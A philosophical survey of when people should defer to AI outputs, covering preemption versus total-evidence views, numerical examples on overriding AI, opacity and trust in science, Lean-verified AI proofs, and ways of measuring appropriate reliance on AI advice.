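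Zagzebski makes a parallel claim about belief. If someone conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working the matter out, they should adopt the authority's belief and set aside their other reasons for or against it. Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), accepts that authorities give people reasons that replace their other reasons, but argues that the parallel with politics ignores important differences between acting and believing.

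The main support for preemption is the *track-record argument*. If a source is right more often than its user, the user gets the most right answers by always adopting the source's answer. A user who mixes in their own opinion either reaches the same answer or departs from the more reliable source's answer.

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann make a related argument about degrees of confidence, which Hexsel reconstructs and defends in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. Suppose a geologist is 80% confident that a slope is stable. A walker has noticed a crack in the rock, which the geologist has also seen, and lowers their own confidence to 70% because of it. But the walker has good reason to think that the geologist is better at judging what cracks mean, and the geologist's 80% already takes this one into account. So the walker has reason to think their new figure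 is less accurate. In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann summarize their view by describing the expert's belief as an "undercutting defeater". It means the walker is no longer justified in relying directly on their own reading of the crack, though it doesn't show that the crack is evidence of stability.

### Weighing the verdict with one's own reasons

Supporters of the *total evidence view*, including Christoph Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy, hold that a person should weigh an authority's verdict together with their own reasons. The verdict may carry great weight, but it never replaces those reasons.

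Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that preemption gives especially bad results when the person and the authority already agree. Suppose a student proves that there are infinitely many primes and an AI then confirms it. Under preemption, the student should now believe the theorem because the AI endorsed it, and no longer because of the proof. That seems worse, since the student understood why the theorem was true and would now only be right about it. Jäger calls preemption a "Hobbesian" approach and prefers a "Socratic" one, in which authorities help people understand.

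The track-record argument doesn't really answer this concern, because it only covers how many answers are right. Someone who wants to know which bus to catch loses nothing by setting aside their own reasons, but a student who does so misses the purpose of the exercise.

### Lange's case against preempting for AI

Lange adapts both views to AI. Under *AI Preemptionism*, the output of a recognised AI authority replaces the user's own reasons for or against a claim in its domain. Under *Total Evidence AI Deference*, the output is a "contributory" reason, which the user combines with their other reasons. Lange thinks that three old objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI, though he admits that preemption is especially tempting in this case because some narrow systems outperform experts and don't get tired.

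Uncritical deference is risky because any authority can overlook something that a novice knows. Lange expects users to forget this more easily with an AI, because they see its good statistical record and assume that it has already considered whatever they know. For example, a doctor may assume that a system has accounted for a patient's pneumonia last month when nobody entered it in the system.

Lange's second objection is that preemption can trap people in bad communities. If a sect teaches someone to trust its leader, and they replace their own reasons with the leader's verdicts, they have little basis for questioning the leader. Lange thinks AI could make such traps harder to see by shaping what people read without their noticing. He adds that AI systems lack the usual warning signs of a bad authority, such as hesitation and self-doubt. That claim is too strong for chatbots, which often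 express doubt, though this is useful only if they do so when their answers are likely to be wrong.

Finally, preemption cuts people off from their own reasons for a belief. A doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an AI's opaque verdict loses those reasons and gets no others in their place. With a human expert, a colleague can often reconstruct the reasons because they are at least of a familiar kind.

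The first two objections are mainly about people who misjudge how good a source is, and the total evidence view only partly protects against that. Someone who wildly overrates an AI will give its verdict so much weight that nothing else matters, which has much the same effect as preempting. A preemptionist can also point out that people who set aside their own reasons about a question can still use their reasons about the source. Hexsel uses this point to answer Lackey, who discusses an American gynaecologist who abused patients under cover of his medical authority. Lackey argued that under preemption, a patient would have to believe a doctor who said that such a procedure was standard. Hexsel replies that the patient can reason, without any medical knowledge, that an abuser would say the same thing as an honest doctor, so the assurance is no evidence of honesty. The same reasoning applies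 to a shop's chatbot that recommends the shop's own brand of vitamins, since it would probably do so whether or not they were the best.

Unlike the first two, Lange's third objection holds even when the user is right about the source. It is also the one that matters most to people who need to maintain their own judgment, and Lange argues that the total evidence view helps protect experts from losing their skills.

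### Four reasons to withhold deference

Lange turns his view into a rule. The user should withhold or revisit deference if any of four conditions holds, and should otherwise defer. Suppose a family doctor uses an AI that judges from photographs whether moles are cancerous:

- *Domain mismatch.* The question lies outside the domain in which developers have validated the system. The doctor photographs a rash instead of a mole.
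- *Signs of unreliability.* There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. The doctor learns that the system often misses cancers on dark skin.
- *A conflicting authority.* A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees. A dermatologist has looked at the same mole and thinks it is cancerous.
- *Evidence the AI lacked.* The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider. The patient mentions that the mole has doubled in size since the spring, which a single photograph can't show.

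The last condition will very often hold for chatbots, since a chatbot answering a question about somebody's knee, lease or marriage usually has only what the user typed. Lange suggests that the user can either give the AI the missing facts and ask again, or weigh those facts against its answer. Asking again is usually the better first step, because the new answer can draw on both the added facts and whatever skill the AI has at interpreting them.

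The rule looks much like the preemption that Lange rejects. Constantin and Grundmann never asked laypeople to ignore everything they knew. In the version that Hexsel defends, an expert's opinion screens off a layperson's evidence only if the evidence belongs to the expert's domain and the layperson has no reason to think that the expert ignored it. These conditions already cover the cases of the rash and the growing mole. Evidence of recurring errors would give the doctor a reason to stop treating the system as an authority at all. If a dermatologist disagreed with the system, the doctor would have two authorities whose verdicts can't both replace the doctor's own.

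Suppose none of the four conditions holds. The system classifies a mole as harmless, but the doctor, looking at the same features in the same photograph, thinks it looks suspicious. Under both Lange's rule and qualified preemption, the doctor should defer. The two are nearly the same as instructions about which answer to adopt.

Some differences remain. Lange's fourth condition applies when the AI may plausibly have missed something, even if the doctor has no reason to believe that it did. His definition also lets the doctor's suspicion affect their confidence, even when it doesn't change the answer. And a doctor who follows Lange has to keep forming opinions to compare with the AI's verdict, while a strict preemptionist has less use for their own opinion once they have that verdict. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what duties people would still have towards those who know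 more if preemption were false. Lange's answer, in effect, is that they should usually do what a preemptionist would do, but stay alert for exceptions.

### When overriding the AI pays

An illustrative example shows how much the exceptions could matter. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and an AI answers them correctly 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is right on 70% of the questions that the AI gets right and on 70% of those that it gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, one would expect:

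| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| **Person wrong** | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of these, or 79%. The track-record argument is therefore correct that a person who knows nothing else should side with the AI every time.

The person's opinion is still informative, however. The person and the AI agree on 66 questions, and their shared answer is right on 63 of them, or about 95%. So the person should be about 95% confident in the AI's answer when they agree with it and 79% confident when they don't. A strict preemptionist who went by the AI's record alone would be 90% confident in both cases, which is too low when the two agree and too high when they disagree. In this example, the person does best to adopt the AI's answer every time, as preemption recommends, but to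 take their own opinion into account when deciding how confident to be, as the total evidence view recommends.

Now suppose that the person is much better on some questions than on others and can recognise which these are. On 30% of the questions, they feel sure of their ground and are right 95% of the time. (To average 70% overall, they must be right only about 59% of the time on the rest.) The AI is right 90% of the time on both groups. If the person overrides the AI only where they feel sure, their accuracy is:

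0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 90% = 91.5%

This is better than the 90% they would get by always deferring. But suppose that the person feels just as sure and is actually right on only 80% of those questions:

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 90% = 87%

In the second case, overriding the AI does more harm than good. Across 2,000 questions, the person corrects 48 of the AI's mistakes but changes 108 of its right answers to wrong ones, whereas the person in the first case corrects 57 mistakes and spoils 27 right answers. The second person could still point to 48 mistakes they caught, which may be why people in this position don't find out that they should stop overriding the AI.

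Philosophers have debated much the same question without the numbers. Lackey suggested that a layperson would do better than a strict preemptionist by adopting all of an expert's views except those the layperson was sure were wrong. Grundmann replied that laypeople are often certain of things that are false. Hexsel adds that a layperson may be confident because they know so little about the subject. Both sides could accept the arithmetic above, since Lackey's policy works for someone who is right 95% of the time when sure, while Grundmann's warning applies to someone who is right 80% of the time when sure.

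Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether people can tell when their own judgment is better than the AI's. Experiments can test this, and the answer may differ between a surgeon and a first-year student. People can also collect some evidence about themselves by keeping a written record of the times they override the AI. Even a short record is useful, because someone with 95% accuracy would expect to get 19 of 20 confident judgments right, while someone with 80% accuracy would expect to get 16 right and would get 19 or more only about 7% of the time.

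### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

The assumption that a person and an AI make errors independently is convenient but often false. If a person learned history from the same mistaken books that were in an AI's training data, both will tend to be wrong about the same battles.

If the person's overall accuracy stays at 70% and the AI's at 90%, but the person is wrong on 75% of the questions that the AI gets wrong, instead of 30%, then the AI is right in 90% of their disagreements and 90% of their agreements. The person's opinion no longer adds any information, so the strict preemptionist's 90% is exactly right. This is roughly what one would expect if the AI had already made full use of everything the person knew, which is the situation Constantin and Grundmann had in mind. If the person is wrong on every question that the AI gets wrong, the AI is right in every disagreement,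 but when the two agree, their shared answer is right only 87.5% of the time, slightly below the AI's overall accuracy.

Correlation also changes the value of overriding. Overriding the AI raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the AI on the questions where they feel sure, and the AI's average over all questions may be a poor guide to that. Suppose the person is right on 95% of those questions. If they feel sure because the questions are easy, the AI might be right on 98% of them, and overriding it would lower overall accuracy from 90% to 89.1%. But if they feel sure because they have local knowledge that the AI lacks, the AI might be right on only 70%, and overriding it would raise overall accuracy to 97.5%. A nurse who has watched a patient for a week is in a much better position to overrule an AI about that patient than about a drug's usual dose.

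For the same reason, a user who checks Lange's third condition by asking a similar AI should take disagreement more seriously than agreement.

### When one mistake is worse than another

So far every mistake has counted the same. Now suppose a doctor and an AI both read wrist X-rays, and half of the wrists are fractured. Both have the accuracies from the first example, for fractured and healthy wrists alike, and their errors are independent. If missing a fracture is five times as bad as ordering an unnecessary second scan, a second scan is worth ordering whenever the chance of a fracture is above one in six, or about 17%.

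The AI reports no fracture, but the doctor thinks the wrist is broken. If the doctor preempts and goes only by the AI's record, the chance of a fracture is 10%, so they send the patient home. If they also weigh their own opinion, the chance is 21%, so they order the scan. They still think the AI is probably right, but they consider a 21% chance of a fracture too high to skip the scan.

This is probably the best practical argument for the total evidence view. Both views recommend the same belief about the wrist, but their confidence levels differ enough to change what the doctor should do. The advantage depends on the doctor's opinion adding information to the AI's, so it disappears if the doctor merely repeats the AI's mistakes.

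Lange says that high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, finance and aerospace call for more rigorous standards of reliability before anyone defers to an AI. That is sensible when there is time for a second scan or another opinion, but less helpful when the only alternative is a less reliable judgment. If a pilot has ten seconds to choose between a warning system that is right 90% of the time and a hunch that is right 70% of the time, and both kinds of error would be equally disastrous, the high stakes are a reason to follow the system.

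### Moral questions and questions with no agreed answer

Experts can disagree about a question that will have a clear answer later. Economists may be divided over whether there will be a recession next year, but in two years anyone will be able to score their forecasts and an AI's. An AI can build a track record on such questions, although that record may not exist yet when a user needs advice.

Deference is harder to justify on moral questions, because nobody has a list of correct answers with which to score either the person or the AI. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should move her father into a care home against his wishes. Some of what she needs to know is factual, such as how likely he is to fall again or what the home would cost, and she can defer on those points for the usual reasons. But how much his safety matters compared with his wish to stay in his own home is a moral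 question, so the track-record argument doesn't apply to it.

Even Hexsel, who defends preemption, doesn't extend it to philosophical questions. Experts in his sense must have a substantial number of true beliefs about their field, and he suspects most philosophers don't. An AI trained on everything philosophers have written would have the same problem.

Zagzebski is more hopeful about moral authority. She thinks people can still recognise the wisdom of figures such as Socrates and the Buddha, and that traditions have preserved it. She also has a second test, which doesn't need a list of answers. An authority's belief is worth adopting if a person conscientiously judges that it is more likely to survive their future reflection than a belief they form alone. The woman could try this test on the chatbot if she had taken its advice before and could look back on how well it held up. But if she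 reflected in conversation with the same chatbot, its influence would spoil the test.

Some philosophers doubt that people should want to defer on such matters. In *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics*, Kallestrup and Cavasin discuss Ernest Sosa's contrast between questions of value, where people seek first-hand insight, and practical questions, where they defer to others for information. They find the contrast too neat, and everyday examples seem to support them. An engineer may want to see for herself why a bridge stands up, and a man who has lost his temper may reasonably take a friend's word that he is being unfair.

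It is also unclear what a moral expert would be good at. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, compare accounts on which moral experts are epistemic authorities, skilled agents or both, and see no convincing reason to reduce moral expertise to any one of these. A chatbot might know every argument about care homes and still lack the skill of a good nurse, who notices that the father is frightened of losing his dog and finds a way to talk to him about it.

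The woman can still learn from the chatbot without treating it as an authority. If it points out that she has been holding her exhaustion against herself when it is a legitimate part of the decision, she can judge that point on its merits without knowing how often the chatbot has been right before.

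## Answers whose derivation the user cannot follow

The woman deciding about her father's care could judge the chatbot's point about her exhaustion because she could follow it. For many AI outputs, nobody can follow the derivation. An image classifier might flag a tumour by combining millions of numbers, and the engineers who trained it could inspect every one without learning why it flagged that scan. Hardwig's layperson relies on a chain of people that ends with somebody who has the evidence. If the chain ends in an opaque AI, it isn't obvious that anyone knows the answer, even when the answer is correct.

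### Koskinen's argument

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, called a process opaque to a person who doesn't know everything relevant about it. That describes most people and their refrigerators, and they could fix it by reading up. A process is *essentially* opaque to people if human limits prevent them from ever knowing all of it. Humphreys thought in 2009 that scientific simulations had already become too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. Koskinen thinks the same of many current AI systems, and argues that this causes a problem for science in particular:

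1. Science is now so collaborative that scientists constantly depend on work they couldn't check themselves.
2. To depend on it responsibly, they must trust the colleagues who did it, which is more than relying on them. A rope that breaks disappoints the climber who relied on it, but only a person can betray someone's trust.
3. Only agents who can answer for their conduct are fit objects of this trust.
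4. Scientists may use an instrument that they don't understand, provided that somebody accountable does understand it. People who cross a bridge are really trusting its engineers.
5. Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque AI, and the AI can't answer for itself. Scientists who use one therefore depend on something they can't trust, with nobody behind it whom they could trust instead.

Koskinen concludes that the accepted account of how science produces knowledge no longer fits what scientists do, not that scientists should stop using AI.

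Step 2 demands trust in a colleague, even one with a good record. One reason is that colleagues can commit fraud. Another, given by Torsten Wilholt, is that research involves choosing between risks. A pathologist who sets the threshold at which a cell counts as cancerous is deciding how many missed cancers to accept in return for fewer false alarms. Everyone who later uses the counts depends on that decision and can ask the pathologist to defend it. A trained classifier involves a similar trade-off, but perhaps nobody chose it.

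Koskinen also describes an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small round patch of jumbled colours. When they put the printed patch in a scene, image classifiers labelled the image a toaster, almost regardless of the lighting, the camera angle or what else was in the picture. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but an equally bad mistake about a cell or a galaxy could go unnoticed for years.

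### Is a good track record enough?

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek think scientists can be justified in relying on a process that nobody can follow. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain that process. For example, people knew things by sight long before anyone understood the retina. Scientists can follow the procedures for testing a computer simulation even when they can't follow the simulation itself. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence about its reliability: verifying and validating the program, testing whether its results hold when the assumptions change, looking at its past successes and failures, and asking experts.

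Koskinen accepts that this describes current practice well, but objects that Durán and Formanek don't separate trust from reliance or address responsibility. The criticism is fair but looks fixable. People run the tests, and they can run them carelessly or hide the failures, so trust in Koskinen's full sense can apply to these people. The head of a laboratory can answer for how thoroughly it tested a classifier without knowing how the classifier works. If that is enough, step 4 is too demanding. But the head can't answer for how the classifier will behave in conditions that nobody thought to test, such as when a picture has a strange patch in it.

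An AI's track record can also be good without supporting the claim that matters. Suppose astronomers find that a classifier correctly labels 97% of galaxies of a rare type and 97% of ordinary ones. They run it on a million new galaxies, of which 1,000 are of the rare type. It finds 970 of them but also labels 29,970 ordinary galaxies as rare, so only about 3% of the galaxies it flags are of the rare type. The astronomers can check the 30,940 flagged galaxies themselves, which is far less work than checking a million. Duede argues that opacity is harmless when an AI is used this way, to suggest hypotheses that scientists then justify by other means, and Koskinen agrees.

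Another reply is that opaque AI raises no new problem, because people are opaque too. Andy Clark points out that people rely on their memories without inspecting how memory works. John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics demand more transparency from automated decision-making than human decision-makers can offer. Koskinen answers that scientists don't accept opaque mental processes as justification. A chemist may get an idea from a dream but has to support it with evidence that others can examine, whereas an opaque AI's output may be the only support available.

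Counting the scientist and the AI as a single agent doesn't help either. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow such extended agents only if the human could notice something going wrong, and with an opaque classifier the human often couldn't. Clark drops that requirement, but he counts a device as part of someone's mind only if they accept what it gives them more or less automatically. Scientists who keep testing an AI for weaknesses don't accept its answers that way.

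Koskinen seems right that opaque AI differs from Hardwig's physics collaboration, in which no single author had all the evidence but the group did. With an opaque AI, even the whole community may have only evidence about the source and none for the claim itself. A reliabilist can still call the result knowledge, and for a well-tested system that seems reasonable. But the community can no longer find a mistake by going back over the reasoning, or explain why the answer is true.

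### Testimony without a testifier

A user who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol and reads "78°C" seems to learn it much as they would from a chemist. Philosophers call learning from what others say *testimony*, and most hold that a speaker testifies only if they intend to communicate something. Bell presumes that current AI systems have no such intentions. If so, the chatbot hasn't testified, and it is unclear what the user has learned from.

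One could treat the answer as an instrument reading, which works for ethanol but is awkward when the user objects and the AI replies. Other philosophers have changed the vocabulary. Hauswald revised the term "epistemic authority", and Ori Freiman coined "AI-testimony". Bell calls this approach the Revisionary Stance and doubts that it does much to settle the important questions, such as which of two disagreeing chatbots a layperson should believe.

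Bell's alternative is to model the AI as a testifier, based on Mary Hesse's 1966 account of analogies in science. Physicists modelled gas molecules as billiard balls because molecules also bounce off one another, but no physicist ever used the model to work out the colour of a molecule, since molecules have none. Bell would apply the same caution to AI, so a conclusion about human witnesses applies to AI only if it depends on properties that people and AI share. Using the model doesn't require anyone to claim that an AI literally testifies.

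A chatbot that changes its answer whenever the user sounds displeased is unreliable for the same reason a witness who did this would be, because the answers depend on the questioner's mood as well as on the facts. The comparison doesn't show that the chatbot is afraid of the user, even if we would conclude that the witness was afraid.

Some philosophers think a listener may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt, while reductionists think the listener needs independent grounds for thinking the speaker reliable. The first view is surely appealing partly because people who say false things risk their reputations and friendships. These risks don't apply to a chatbot, so a user may need evidence that it is reliable on a topic, even if they would need none before following a stranger's directions to the station.

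Bell's proposal is useful for working out what to believe, but it doesn't answer Koskinen. Accountability is one of the properties that a witness has and an AI lacks, and modelling the AI as a witness doesn't make it accountable.

### Knowing that and understanding why

A person can know that something is true without understanding why. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt that he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition instead of the details. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He didn't really understand the theorem until years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

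Fortnow had followed the whole derivation, which is more than most users of an AI's answer do, and he still couldn't explain the result. But he found out quickly, because Sipser asked. Messeri and Crockett's 2024 paper is about scientists who lack understanding and don't notice. They found four visions of AI in the scientific literature:

- As an *Oracle*, AI searches and summarises research and suggests hypotheses. (This is a narrower idea than the oracle model.)
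- As a *Surrogate*, it generates data that are hard to collect, for example by standing in for human participants.
- As a *Quant*, it analyses datasets too large or complicated for people.
- As an *Arbiter*, it evaluates papers and funding proposals.

Messeri and Crockett warned that each of these could lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. Scientists may think they can explain a phenomenon when they can only predict it with a model. They may think they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also think AI is objective, with either no standpoint or everyone's combined, when it reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

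Later evidence supports parts of this. A researcher who used AI agents like Flechtner's as Surrogates for citizens would see a much narrower range of opinion than exists. Oertel and colleagues' finding about programmers who relied heavily on a chatbot also suggests a loss of understanding. But an illusion also requires that researchers overlook what they have lost, and neither study shows this. The loss of understanding therefore seems well supported in some settings, while the illusion is still mostly a plausible worry.

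### What a proof checker verifies

In mathematics, people can accept an answer from an opaque source even if it has no track record. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a problem that starts with a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the conditions. With *n* switches, there are 2^n settings to try. The hypothesis held that no algorithm could do fundamentally better, and that every algorithm would need about 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number *c* above zero.

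In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the main term in the new algorithm's running time as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where the O allows for a constant factor. Dividing the exponent by *n* leaves log log n / √log n, again up to a constant. This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any *c* that one might choose, and the hypothesis is false.

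Nobody could have established the claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) by running the algorithm. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the announced running time tries every setting of the variables unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such an input, so the evidence has to come from the proof.

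OpenAI published a version of its proof for Lean, a program that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct. A Lean file contains definitions, a statement of the theorem and a proof with every step spelled out. A small core program checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the file. If an AI produced 99 invalid proofs and one valid one, Lean would reject the 99 and accept the valid one, so the AI's poor record would be no reason to doubt the theorem.

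Mathematicians wanted computers to check their proofs even before AI could write proofs. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tom Hales wanted to convince the world that his proof of the Kepler conjecture was correct, while Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself that one of his own proofs was. Human checkers can miss an error for a long time. László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it, which Babai then repaired.

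A proof checker also meets most of Koskinen's demand, even if the AI that found the proof is opaque. People wrote Lean's core program, understand it and can answer for it, so it is a traditional instrument, like the bridge.

### What people still have to trust

People who accept a theorem because Lean verified it are trusting Lean's core program, its axioms and the hardware. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch predicts that people will find some bugs in Lean, but he is more concerned that somebody will code a theorem incorrectly, so that Lean verifies something other than what they meant.

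Anthropic published its own refutation of the hypothesis with a Lean proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the documentation's warning that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says." Anthropic had AI models compare the file with the paper, and kept the file containing the formal statement short so that people could read it. Carlos Toledo, who replicated both companies' checks, notes that whether the Lean definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem."

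A statement is much easier to read than a proof. Szeider read OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, though with a somewhat slower running time than the one in the paper, which has log log *n* where the formal statement has (log log *n*)². The exponent divided by *n* still shrinks to zero, so this version also refutes the hypothesis.

Sometimes people disagree about which statement they wanted proved. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for a million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. Lean can't settle that dispute, because it is about what the problem should have been.

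A verified theorem doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the file passed even though the argument it had been given was wrong.

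Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in OpenAI's paper controls the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest result in the Lean files needs five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That is a reason not to expect a perfect automatic translator, but a competent person can still compare one formal statement with one sentence in a paper.

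These mismatches hardly matter to somebody who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but they matter a good deal to a student who reads the paper to find out why it is true and takes "verified in Lean" to cover the argument on the page. That student could easily develop the illusion of explanatory depth that Messeri and Crockett describe.

### Understanding after acceptance

Two days after OpenAI announced the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Fortnow wrote that it was "safe to assume" the hypothesis was false, though he hadn't verified the proof. By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof with a slower algorithm. Fortnow told readers who wanted to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of only 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes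 their statement that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own, though they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible approaches.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, followed a similar course. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude produced a Lean proof, Sernau simplified it, and Rubinstein wrote an exposition. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) draws on all three to give a short derivation, but readers must look elsewhere for one of the necessary bounds, so even a reader of a proof written for humans may have to take a step on trust.

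In both cases people had good reason to accept the theorem before they understood it. In mathematics, the people who vouch for a new proof have normally understood it first. Knowing early which results are worth the effort of understanding is probably an improvement. But the explanations came from people who already knew how to read and write such proofs. In a field with fewer such people, mathematicians might accept results just as quickly without coming to understand them.

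### The value of thinking for oneself

If a program can certify an answer and specialists will explain it later, other people may wonder why they should work anything out themselves. Hardwig showed that people can work out only a small share of their beliefs for themselves, so *epistemic autonomy*, or thinking for oneself, would be a poor ideal if it meant depending on no one. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) instead treat autonomy as a matter of degree.

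Treating autonomy as a matter of degree makes sense of what Fortnow did. He took it on trust that the hypothesis was false, then reasoned about what followed. He pointed out that results resting on the hypothesis might still be true, and that the algorithm offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Someone who had read only that AI had solved a hard problem could easily have got both points wrong. Fortnow showed less autonomy than O'Donnell, who worked through the mathematics, but far more than a person who repeats the headline.

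Thinking for oneself also benefits other people. Szeider read the Lean statement himself instead of just taking OpenAI's word for it, and his reading is useful to everyone who will never open the file. If he had simply believed OpenAI, his agreement would have added no evidence. Preemption might give each person the most accurate answer available today and still leave a community with too few people able to spot the next bad definition.

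People also seem to want understanding for its own sake. Mazor and Pass proved something that Lean had already verified, and it is hard to see why they would do that, or why anyone would read their proof, if mathematicians cared only about whether the hypothesis was false.

More autonomy isn't always better, because it takes time. Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result in his own field. The effort is worth making when one will later have to judge, explain or build on the answer. A pharmacist needs to understand why two common drugs interact, but can look up the boiling point of ethanol. Even where understanding matters, using AI needn't reduce autonomy. Fortnow recommends asking an AI for help when stuck on a step of a proof, so the reader still has to follow the rest.

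## Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

Counting how often people agree with an AI, or asking how much they trust it, gives misleading results about whether they know when to follow it and when to keep their own answer.

### Why agreement and trust mislead

Suppose a radiologist's reports match an AI's on 90 of 100 scans. The radiologist may be relying heavily on the AI, but one who never saw its output might match it just as often if both were good at reading scans. Counting how often people change their answers after seeing the AI's isn't much better, since a change can be for the worse. Eight of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported agreement rates and eight reported switching rates, though every study also used some measure that accounted for whether the AI was right.

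Trust scores only partly predict how often people follow an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. Participants who trusted the AI less tended to make more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A distrustful user who checks a claim and finds it correct may follow the AI for better reasons than a trusting user does.

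### Answering twice

Most researchers now have each participant answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used this design. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used it to define two measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
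- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. A perfect score is 1 on both.

Here is an illustrative example with 100 yes-or-no questions:

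| Before the advice | Cases | What the person does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| **Only the AI right** | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
| **Only the person right** | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| **Both wrong** | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| **Total** | 100 | | 78 |

Relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.8, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.4. The person's final accuracy is 78%, much better than the 60% they managed alone but slightly worse than the AI's 80%. Perfect selection, which means choosing the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it, would give 90%. The person kept their own answer over the AI's ten times and was right in only four, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

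Agreement and switching rates would not show any of this. The person switches in 30 of their 40 disagreements with the AI and ends up agreeing with it on 90 questions. Someone who chose perfectly when to switch would have the same rates but would get 90 answers right instead of 78.

Ten of the 22 studies measured overreliance in an older way, by counting how often the person's final answer matched the AI's when the AI was wrong. In the example, that happens in 16 of 20 cases, but in ten of those the person had already given the same wrong answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because the AI only confirmed what the person thought. Excluding them makes sense for studying when advice changes minds, but it can hide harm. A doctor unsure of a wrong diagnosis might have ordered another test if the AI hadn't confirmed it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that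 people may look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a simple text classifier, and the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on half of them. Among participants who saw only its verdicts, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. This means they switched away from about 28% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, almost the same as the 30% rate at which they switched when it was right. They seem mostly to have stuck with their first answer whether or not the advice was good, although the researchers took the 72% figure as a sign that people were fairly good at recognising wrong advice.

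A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 39%, while their relative self-reliance was 69%, not significantly different from the first group's. By contrast, in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, a drawback that measuring only relative AI reliance would have missed.

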